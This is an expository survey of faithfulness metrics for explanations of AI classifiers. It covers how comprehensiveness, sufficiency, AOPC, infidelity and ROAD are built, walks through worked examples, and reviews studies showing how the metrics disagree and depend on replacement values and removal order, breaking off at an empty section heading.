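# Disagreement among faithfulness metrics and how the metrics themselves are tested

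## What a faithfulness metric is and how it is built

A faithfulness metric takes an AI model and an explanation of one of the model's outputs, and returns a number for how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. These metrics belong to explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models, especially neural networks, produce their outputs. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce explanations and a fair number of metrics to score them. The metrics often disagree, so an explanation can rank near the top under one and near the bottom under another. Changing a single setting within one metric can also change how it ranks explanations.

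### Scores, attributions and faithfulness

Much of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as film reviews into positive or negative. A classifier gives each category a number, typically a probability, and outputs the category with the highest number. That number is the model's score for the input, written $s(x)$. If someone then alters the input, the score still refers to the category the model chose for the original input, even if another category now has a higher number. For example, if a review scores 0.9 for "positive" and 0.5 after the word "superb" is removed, the score has dropped by 0.4.

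The input consists of features, such as pixels, words, or the columns of a table. An attribution is a list of numbers, $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, each representing how much one feature mattered to the score. An explanation method is a procedure that produces attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient, meaning its sensitivity to small changes in each feature, along a straight line from a neutral input (the baseline) to the real one. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a feature changes the score when it is added, over every order in which the features could be added. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results.

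These methods can give very different numbers for the same prediction even when all of them are implemented correctly. Sarpong and Commey take a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, at the point $x = 1$. The curve is nearly flat there, so the plain gradient, which measures the effect of a small change in $x$, is about 0.034 and makes the feature look irrelevant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives about 0.993 because it measures the entire rise in the output from the baseline to $x = 1$.

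Some explanations name a set of important features without scoring them. Such a set is called a rationale, written $R$. Keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring features turns any attribution into a rationale.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

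Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness evaluation should not involve human judgement at all, which leaves measurements on the model. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

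Developers need faithfulness scores to choose among many explanation methods, because they find it hard to tell which one best captures how their model works (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*). Auditors need the scores to check explanations that carry legal weight, such as the reasons a US lender must give for refusing credit, a case examined in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

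### A metric as three choices

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's paper also has the cleanest account of what goes into a metric. Whoever designs one has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. In symbols:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

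Here $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is one comparison between the original input $x$ and an altered input $x'$. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons the metric makes. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response in each comparison, using only the scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ and, in some metrics, the explanation's numbers. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by taking their mean. For example, a simple metric might delete the top-ranked word of a review, then the top two, then the top three, and average the three drops in the score, counting larger drops as better.

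Shanklin and colleagues add some conditions to keep the three parts separate. For example, a designer may not use the model's scores to choose the altered inputs, and a better grade on one comparison must never lower the average. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The scheme covers only metrics that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model on what remains.

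### The standard formulas

Two of the most widely used metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with the rationale deleted and $x^{R}$ for the input with everything except the rationale deleted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

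Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the selected words are removed. A large drop is good, since it indicates that the model was using them. The value is negative when the model becomes more confident without them. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words are kept. A small drop is good because it means those words are nearly enough to produce the prediction alone, so despite the name, a lower sufficiency value means a more sufficient rationale.

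Both formulas need a rationale, so an attribution first has to be turned into one by keeping its $k$ highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. They also offer a version that averages the drops for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of using a single length.

The averaging idea came from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked patches of 9 by 9 pixels by their attribution, replaced them one after another with random pixel values, and recorded the score after each replacement. They did this for the first 100 patches, 15.7% of the image, on 5,040 images per dataset. The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency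 Metrics*, write it so that it covers either order of removal:

$$\text{AOPC}_M = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} s\big(x_M^{(0)}\big) - s\big(x_M^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

$L$ is the number of removal steps, $x_M^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of them, and the angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. The 1 in the denominator accounts for the untouched image, whose drop is zero. The subscript $M$ is the order of removal. Under MoRF (most relevant first), the highest-ranked features are removed first, so the score should fall quickly and a high AOPC is good. Under LeRF (least relevant first), the score should stay high for many steps, so a low AOPC is good. Some researchers, including Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, track the model's accuracy over a whole dataset instead of the score for one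 input. A fast fall in accuracy is likewise good under MoRF and bad under LeRF.

AOPC uses only the order of the features. Two other metrics use the attribution's actual numbers and compare them with what the model does. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura, is

$$\mu_F = \underset{S:\,|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\;\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\right)$$

The procedure draws random sets $S$ of $n$ features. For each set, it adds up the attributions, replaces those features with a baseline value, and records the drop in the score. The result is the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. A value near 1 means that removing a set with a larger total attribution tends to lower the score more. An image or a long text has too many sets to try them all, and Bhatt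 and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled estimate may be inaccurate.

Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\phi^{\top} I - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random perturbation, the amount to subtract from each feature. Multiplying each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and summing gives $\phi^\top I$, the predicted drop in the model's output. The square bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better and zero is perfect. It is stricter than faithfulness correlation in that it depends on the attribution's scale. Doubling every number in an attribution doubles every predicted drop, which generally changes the infidelity but leaves the correlation unchanged.

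Yeh and colleagues prove that the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity depends on the perturbation $I$. If $I$ is a tiny change to a single feature, the best attribution is the plain gradient. If $I$ removes one whole feature at a time, the best attribution corresponds to occlusion, a method that scores each feature by the drop its removal causes. For one particular weighting over sets of features, it corresponds to the Shapley value. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which explanation method scores best.

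All of these metrics must also either replace a removed feature with zero, a mean or random noise, or delete it and shorten the text, and the scores depend on that choice. Even so, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC among the common ways to grade attributions for large language models.

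### A worked example

Take a model with three features, each either present or absent. Its score is 0.6 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present (both together still give 0.6), plus 0.3 if $x_3$ is present. The full input scores 0.9. Here are four possible rationales:

| Rationale | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
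| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the first two rows differently. $\{x_1\}$ scores better on sufficiency, 0.3 against 0.6, because $x_1$ alone recovers two thirds of the score. $\{x_3\}$ scores better on comprehensiveness, 0.3 against 0, because $x_2$ does the same job as $x_1$, so deleting only $x_1$ changes nothing. The metrics still disagree when longer rationales are allowed. Among the pairs, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is perfect on sufficiency, but $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is better on comprehensiveness.

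The problem comes from the "or". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that methods which score the parts of an input separately, and the removal tests that go with them, assume linearity, meaning that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails here because whether $x_1$ matters depends on whether $x_2$ is present.

Metrics that use the attribution's numbers have the same problem. Occlusion gives this input the attribution (0, 0, 0.3), since removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not change the output. The Shapley value gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), since $x_1$ adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before $x_2$ and nothing in the other half. Which of the two gets the better infidelity depends on the perturbation. With perturbations that remove one feature at a time, occlusion gets a perfect 0 and the Shapley value gets 0.06. With a perturbation that removes all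 three features at once, the output drops by 0.9. The Shapley numbers add up to 0.9, for an infidelity of 0, while the occlusion numbers add up to 0.3, for an infidelity of 0.36.

For the occlusion attribution, faithfulness correlation is 1 when the sets contain one feature and −1 when they contain two. For the Shapley attribution it is undefined, because every set of a given size has the same attribution sum and a correlation needs both quantities to vary.

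### Rank non-equivalence and rank correlation

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations for which one metric ranks the first explanation strictly higher and the other ranks the second strictly higher. The pair $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ is enough to show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition. Because a single reversal is enough, two metrics that meet the definition may conflict often or rarely.

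Their own proof uses a model with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score. Nobody can therefore blame the result on a freakish model. They construct three attributions, labelled A, B and C here, on a scale where the full input scores 20:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
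| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes first on one metric, and every pair of metrics reverses at least one pair of attributions.

Reversals also occur on trained models. In their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues scored words by plain gradients and by attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight each word. On five of the seven datasets, gradients scored better on comprehensiveness and attention scored better on sufficiency. These are dataset averages, and the sufficiency gaps are only 0.009 to 0.015, so no single reversal is strong evidence.

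Because non-equivalence is all or nothing, researchers who want the degree of disagreement usually reach for Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. It is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks in place of raw values, and when there are no ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. Identical orderings give 1, exactly opposite orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0. Using ranks makes sense here because infidelity and comprehensiveness are on different scales, and the question is whether they put the explanations in the same order.

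For the table above, infidelity ranks the attributions A, B, C and comprehensiveness ranks them C, B, A, so $\rho = -1$. Infidelity against sufficiency (B, C, A) gives −0.5. Sufficiency against comprehensiveness gives 0.5, which many readers would call moderate agreement, even though the two metrics put B and C in opposite orders. With three items and no ties, $\rho$ can take only four values, so these results only illustrate the calculation. Studies that rely on $\rho$ use many more items. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, compute it over the scores that two metrics give to explanations of many images.

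### Reliability and validity

Metrics can agree with each other without being correct. Tomsett and colleagues separate agreement from correctness using two terms from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under consistent conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case faithfulness. A metric that graded explanations by counting their features would be perfectly reliable but have no validity. A valid metric has to be reliable, because a score that changes for no reason isn't measuring anything.

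Checking reliability can rule out a metric but cannot show that it is valid. Tomsett and colleagues note that testing validity requires ground truth, meaning the correct attribution for each input, which is what explanation methods exist to estimate. Shanklin and colleagues would add that "accurately reflects the model" leaves open which claim about the model the explanation makes, so two metrics can disagree even if both measure accurately. Researchers can check reliability without ground truth, using a model, a handful of explanation methods and a set of inputs.

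## How far faithfulness metrics disagree in practice

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues does not show how often metrics reverse one another's rankings on trained models. To measure this, researchers produce explanations with many methods, score all of them with many metrics, and compare the rankings.

### Disagreeing methods and disagreeing metrics

Faithfulness metrics disagree when, for example, one ranks LIME above Integrated Gradients and another does the reverse. People often confuse work on this problem with an earlier finding that explanation methods disagree with each other, as when LIME and Integrated Gradients name different features as the most important for a prediction.

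Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. They also compared six methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network that predicted the defendants' risk labels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Some of that gap may come from feature size, since the first pair scored large image segments and the second scored single pixels.

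*Order in the Court* (2021) had already reported a similar result for language tasks, where LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention weights and three other methods mostly failed to agree. Before then, some researchers had judged attention weights by how closely they correlated with other attributions. The paper rightly argues against this practice, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Faithfulness metrics are supposed to settle disagreements between explanation methods. In an online survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed practitioners either choosing between conflicting explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to choose. If all metrics ranked the same method first, these disagreements would do little harm, because practitioners could use that method.

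### Tables and images, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues reported low correlations between faithfulness metrics on images, and Sarpong and Commey still cite that result as a reason to report several metrics. Two later studies extended the comparison to other kinds of data.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of five tabular datasets, including one of loan applicants and one of spam emails. They explained the predictions with KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing differences in activation back through a network. All three methods need a baseline, and Barr and colleagues tried four: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, the five most similar examples, and five examples from the opposite class.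 They added random explanations as a control.

The first metric, prediction gap on important features (PGI), adds noise to the top $k$ features and averages the absolute change in the model's output. The second, ablation, perturbs features in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance falls. The third, bottleneck distance, summarises each set of explanations as a graph, without perturbing anything, and gives the best score to the set whose graph is closest, on average, to all the others.

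Barr and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that there is little consensus on faithfulness, but their list of the three best explanations per dataset shows more agreement. PGI and ablation gave the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only 4 of the 15 top-three places under bottleneck distance matched theirs, so all of the disagreement in that list comes from this one metric. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance measures how similar explanations are and doesn't assess their quality. If most of the candidates are poor, a poor one will probably score best.

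PGI can also rank explanations incorrectly. Barr and colleagues started with the correct attributions for a logistic regression on synthetic data, which follow from its coefficients, and made the explanations steadily worse by shuffling a growing share of them among the inputs. Only ablation scores got worse at every step. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were assigned to the wrong inputs, and PGI did not rank the sets of explanations in the correct order. On the spam data, with one type of noise, PGI ranked random explanations above Integrated Gradients with the median baseline. The best baseline also changed with $k$, from the opposite-class baseline for $k$ up to 11 to the training sample for 12 to 41 and the median for larger $k$.

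In a much larger study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. They used nine datasets of images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three models per dataset. Scoring 50 inputs for each combination produced 378,000 scores.

One study tested whether the metrics agreed about a method by comparing the spread of its ranks with the spread expected from random ranking, at the 10% significance level. On images, for KernelSHAP and two other SHAP variants, the ranks were significantly closer together than chance in a large majority of cases. For four other methods, including Occlusion and DeepLIFT, they were in only about 27% of cases. These shares combine faithfulness metrics with metrics for stability and simplicity. On faithfulness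 metrics alone, Occlusion's ranks were never significantly closer together than chance.

The table gives the ranks of four methods on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. LRP Attention combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance scores passed back through its layers. DeepLIFT SHAP is another name for Deep SHAP.

| Metric | What it does to the image | Occlusion | LRP Attention | DeepLIFT SHAP | KernelSHAP |
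|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | replaces square patches with random values | 3 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| IROF | replaces whole segments with the mean | 5 | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| Pixel flipping | blackens 224 pixels at a time | 16 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Deletion | removes 50 pixels at a time | 15 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Insertion | restores 50 pixels at a time to a blurred copy | 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| ROAD | fills removed pixels from their neighbours, with noise | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
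| Faithfulness correlation | blackens random sets of pixels | 2 | 16 | 5 | 13 |
| Faithfulness estimate | blackens groups of pixels and correlates drops with attributions | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Monotonicity | replaces groups of pixels with random values | 14 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Infidelity | adds random perturbations | 14 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Sufficiency | nothing; compares explanations across images | 10 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
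| Standard deviation of the ranks | | 5.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

If the metrics ranked 17 methods at random, each method's ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. The ranks of Occlusion and LRP Attention vary at least that much. A researcher who used only pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD would rank LRP Attention first, while one who used only IROF, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency would rank it last or close to last.

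Some of this scatter comes from metrics that do not work in the setting. Klein and colleagues' sufficiency, which differs from DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name, measures how often images with similar explanations receive the same predicted label. ImageNet, one of the three image datasets, has 1,000 labels, so a sample of 50 images will almost never contain enough images with the same label for the metric to be meaningful. Klein and colleagues point this out but keep the metric in the ranking.

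### Metrics that share a mechanism

Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how the metrics work. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all change a few pixels at a time, and they tend to rank methods similarly. Faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate both correlate attributions with changes in the model's output, and they also tend to agree with each other.

Metrics designed to fix faults in older ones rank methods quite differently from them. Blackening pixels creates images unlike the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because it has lost information. ROAD is meant to avoid this by filling the gaps with plausible values, but its rankings correlate negatively with those of the metrics it was meant to improve on. Either the older metrics were mostly measuring strangeness or ROAD introduced its own error, and the correlation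 alone is not enough to determine which.

The grouping also makes it misleading to count how many metrics agree. Agreement among pixel flipping, insertion and deletion is closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and Klein and colleagues warn that several published evaluations relied mainly on metrics from the same group.

A metric can also share its mechanism with an explanation method. Occlusion covers one square window of an image at a time and assigns the resulting drop in the model's score to the pixels in that window. Region perturbation, a test from Samek and colleagues, measures the same kind of drop as it removes patches, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest.

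Suppose the windows and patches are the same squares and both procedures use the same replacement value. Covering square A lowers the score by 0.5, B by 0.3 and C by 0.1, so Occlusion ranks them A, B, C. Region perturbation then removes A first and records a drop of 0.5. No other method can produce a larger drop at the first step, because Occlusion has already run the same test on each square. This is not guaranteed at the second step, because Occlusion never covered two squares together. If A and B provide the same evidence, for example, removing both could lower the score less than removing A and C.

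Klein and colleagues' settings did not match this closely. Their Occlusion windows were 50 pixels wide, overlapping and black, while the patches in region perturbation were 14 or 18 pixels wide and filled with random values. Occlusion still came 3rd of 17 on region perturbation. It came 5th on IROF, which also removes whole areas, but 12th, 15th and 16th on the three metrics that work in small pixel steps. Those metrics need an order for individual pixels, but the Occlusion window moved 25 pixels at a time, so blocks of roughly 25 by 25 pixels received a single value and the order of removal within a block was arbitrary.

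Occlusion's high rank on region perturbation is fair if users want to know the effect of removing a region, which is exactly what Occlusion measures. The rank is weak evidence of anything else, because the metric repeats much of the measurement that produced the explanation.

### Results from 2026

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, ran 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics on four models that process documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters, using eight datasets. Two of the models read only text, one also uses the position of words on the page, and one adds the page image.

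This study found more agreement than the earlier ones. Five metrics correlated strongly with each other: AOPC, the faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency, and ABPC, which measures the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the attributions of $n$ removed features match the resulting drop in the score, correlated moderately with the rest, at around 0.5 to 0.65.

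Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with any other faithfulness metric, so Saifullah and colleagues looked at the raw scores to find out why. Their version of monotonicity gives 1 if the model's output moves in one direction throughout the removal and 0 otherwise. Even a small reversal gives a 0, and most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two that use attention weights. Both metrics mostly failed to distinguish the methods, rather than ranking them in a different order.

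The 2026 results only partly match the earlier ones. Saifullah and colleagues also find that metrics fall into groups, with some standing apart from the rest, but their main group is larger. In Klein and colleagues' benchmark, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation belonged to different groups, but Saifullah and colleagues find that AOPC, a close relative of pixel flipping, agrees strongly with faithfulness correlation.

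A likely reason is that Saifullah and colleagues standardised the settings. Their feature-removal metrics all removed the same units (words or image patches) and replaced them with the same values. Klein and colleagues' metrics used different replacements (black pixels, random values, means and blurs) and steps of different sizes. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same methods and models with both standardised and varied settings.

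Standardisation also brings back the problem of shared mechanisms, because the explanation methods used the same units and replacement values as the metrics. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, and Feature Ablation, which replaces one unit at a time and records the drop, also ranked near the top. Both did especially well on the faithfulness estimate, which correlates attributions with the drops that removal causes. If the metric removed the same units one at a time, Feature Ablation would get a perfect correlation by construction. Saifullah and colleagues removed 1% of the units per step, so the match is looser, but the metric still favours these two methods.

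Their conclusion about infidelity may not hold in other settings either. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a new metric and compares it with older ones. With all the data pooled, the new metric correlated at 0.63 with faithfulness correlation and only weakly with infidelity. When the paper ranked four explanation methods separately within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the average correlations were 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. Pooled figures mix differences between methods with differences between datasets and models, so the second calculation is closer to the choice a practitioner faces. By that measure, infidelity carries information about which method is better, though with a correlation of 0.43 the two metrics could still often rank a pair of methods in opposite orders.

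Metrics also disagree when researchers use them to compare models. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports a case in which insertion, deletion and IROF did not rank the same model first, and recommends publishing such conflicts. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviews eleven surveys of the field and finds that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreement between metrics.

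### Near-ties and clear winners

Disagreement would matter much less if metrics only swapped methods that were almost equally good, since metrics will order tied methods differently by chance. Saifullah and colleagues tested which differences between methods were statistically significant and found that many were not, even where the average ranks were far apart. They advise caution about ranking one method over another.

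Metrics also tend to agree about the worst methods. In Klein and colleagues' image results, DeepLIFT SHAP ranks above KernelSHAP on all eleven faithfulness metrics, including those that disagree about nearly everything else. But this is an easy case. Klein and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with only ten altered copies of each image to estimate the importance of 196 image squares, so its explanations were probably close to noise. The agreement shows only that the metrics can detect a badly estimated explanation, and PGI failed to do even that in Barr and colleagues' spam example.

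Near-ties do not easily explain the reversals among the stronger methods. LRP Attention ranks above DeepLIFT SHAP on five of the eleven metrics and below it on six, often by many places. On ROAD, LRP Attention ranks 1st and DeepLIFT SHAP 9th, while on IROF they rank 16th and 4th. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so a difference of eight places could still be small. But LRP Attention ranks first on three metrics and in the bottom two on three others, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. LRP Attention's scores also come from only one of the three image models, because attention methods need a transformer, while DeepLIFT SHAP's come from all three.

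A better test would count reversals only among pairs of methods whose scores differ by a statistically significant margin on both metrics. Klein and colleagues have published all their scores, so other researchers could run this test.

Even when methods tie, the choice between them can change the explanation a reader gets. Occlusion, raw attention weights and Integrated Gradients were the three best methods overall in Saifullah and colleagues' benchmark, but they explained the same model differently. For a model that sorts scanned documents by type, up to 80% of the most important features were in the page image according to raw attention, while most were in the text according to Integrated Gradients.

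## How masking, seeds and datasets change the scores

Differences in settings may explain why Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement than Klein and colleagues. These settings also matter within a single metric, where changing only the replacement value, removal order, patch size, random seed or dataset can change the ranking of the same explanation methods.

### Replacement values

The replacement value determines how much the model's output changes when a feature is removed, so it also determines which features should rank first. This happens even with a linear model such as $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$. At the input $(1, 5)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ should rank first. Adding noise that averages 0.5 instead changes the output by 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Gradient × Input, which multiplies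 each feature's gradient by its value, gives (3, 5), while the plain gradient gives (3, 1). Gradient × Input therefore scores better when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient scores better when noise is added, though both describe the model correctly.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. When features are replaced with zero, the best methods are Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE, which scores pixels by the model's output on randomly masked images. When noise is added instead, they conclude that the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The proof for added noise seems to contain a sign error, since adding noise that is always positive to features with positive weights raises the output, while a better score on the metric requires the output to fall. The main point still holds,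 because the feature's own value drops out of the calculation when noise is added.

They then tested trained networks with Deletion, which averages the model's output as the top-ranked pixels are replaced (lower is better). They ran more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 kinds of replacement, including zero, the dataset's mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement. Tomsett and colleagues had reported a similar reversal when switching between mean and random colours.

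Insertion, which starts from an image of only replacement values and restores the top-ranked pixels first, gave much more stable rankings on this network. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, as measured by the distance between the network's internal representations of the image and of the nearest training image. Insertion therefore mostly gives high scores to methods that quickly make an unfamiliar image resemble the training data, so its rankings may be reliable without being a valid measure of faithfulness.

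A good replacement removes information without making the image strange, and none of the 11 replacements did both. The network assigned confident labels even to images made entirely of filler. A generative model can fill the gaps with the same information that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation marks the snow, the generative model fills the hole with more snow, and the score does not fall. Picard and colleagues propose an image optimised so that the activations feeding the network's last layer are zero. This gives a better trade-off, but each model needs its own replacement image.

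### Removal order and ROAD

MoRF mostly tests whether the top of a ranking is right, and LeRF tests whether the bottom is. A method can find the few most important pixels and still order the rest badly, so some conflict between the two is legitimate. But *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) shows with three methods that the conflict also depends on the value that replaces the removed pixels.

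| Order | Patches from a random training image | Patches filled in by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| LeRF | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

Changing either setting alone changes the ranking, and changing both restores it. Blücher and colleagues explain this by arguing that each order is informative only with some replacements. If a replacement destroys the image quickly, the score drops sharply under MoRF whichever patches are replaced first, and only LeRF separates the methods. If a replacement degrades the image slowly, the score stays high under LeRF for every method, and only MoRF separates them. The table fits this explanation if the diffusion model's fill degrades the image more slowly, as seems likely, because LRP then comes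 first in both informative cases.

Their remedy, symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the area under the MoRF curve from the area under the LeRF curve, so a random ordering scores about zero whatever the replacement. They report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of replacement, patch design and model. Picard and colleagues tried the same measure with 10 replacements and 12 explanation methods and found it as unstable as Deletion. They think the earlier test missed this instability because it lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the same idea, calculating its main faithfulness score as the Insertion area minus the Deletion area.

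Rong and colleagues had offered another explanation for the conflict, the shape of the removed area. Their analysis starts from ROAR, the remove-and-retrain metric. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR removes it, but the retrained model can still get the answer from the position of the blank patch. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad MoRF score.

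To find out how much this matters on real images, they trained a network on the masks alone, which record only which pixels the explanation selected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their metric, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with an average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours weighted twice as heavily as the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues compared this fill with the dataset mean on eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient), and three noise-averaged variants of each. The table gives the rank correlations between evaluations.

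| Evaluations compared | Mean fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the mean fill, the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four variants under MoRF and the best under LeRF. With ROAD's fill, it was the best under both. Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because of the results in the last two rows, and this cut the computing time by about 99%.

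Leakage through the mask probably doesn't fully explain why the new fill raised the correlation. The correlation also rose, from 0.01 to 0.58, when the model was not retrained and so had no chance to learn what the mask shapes mean. The more natural-looking images are a likelier cause in that case. ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring attribution maps improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons, even though blurring cannot add any information about the model.

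### Size and number of patches

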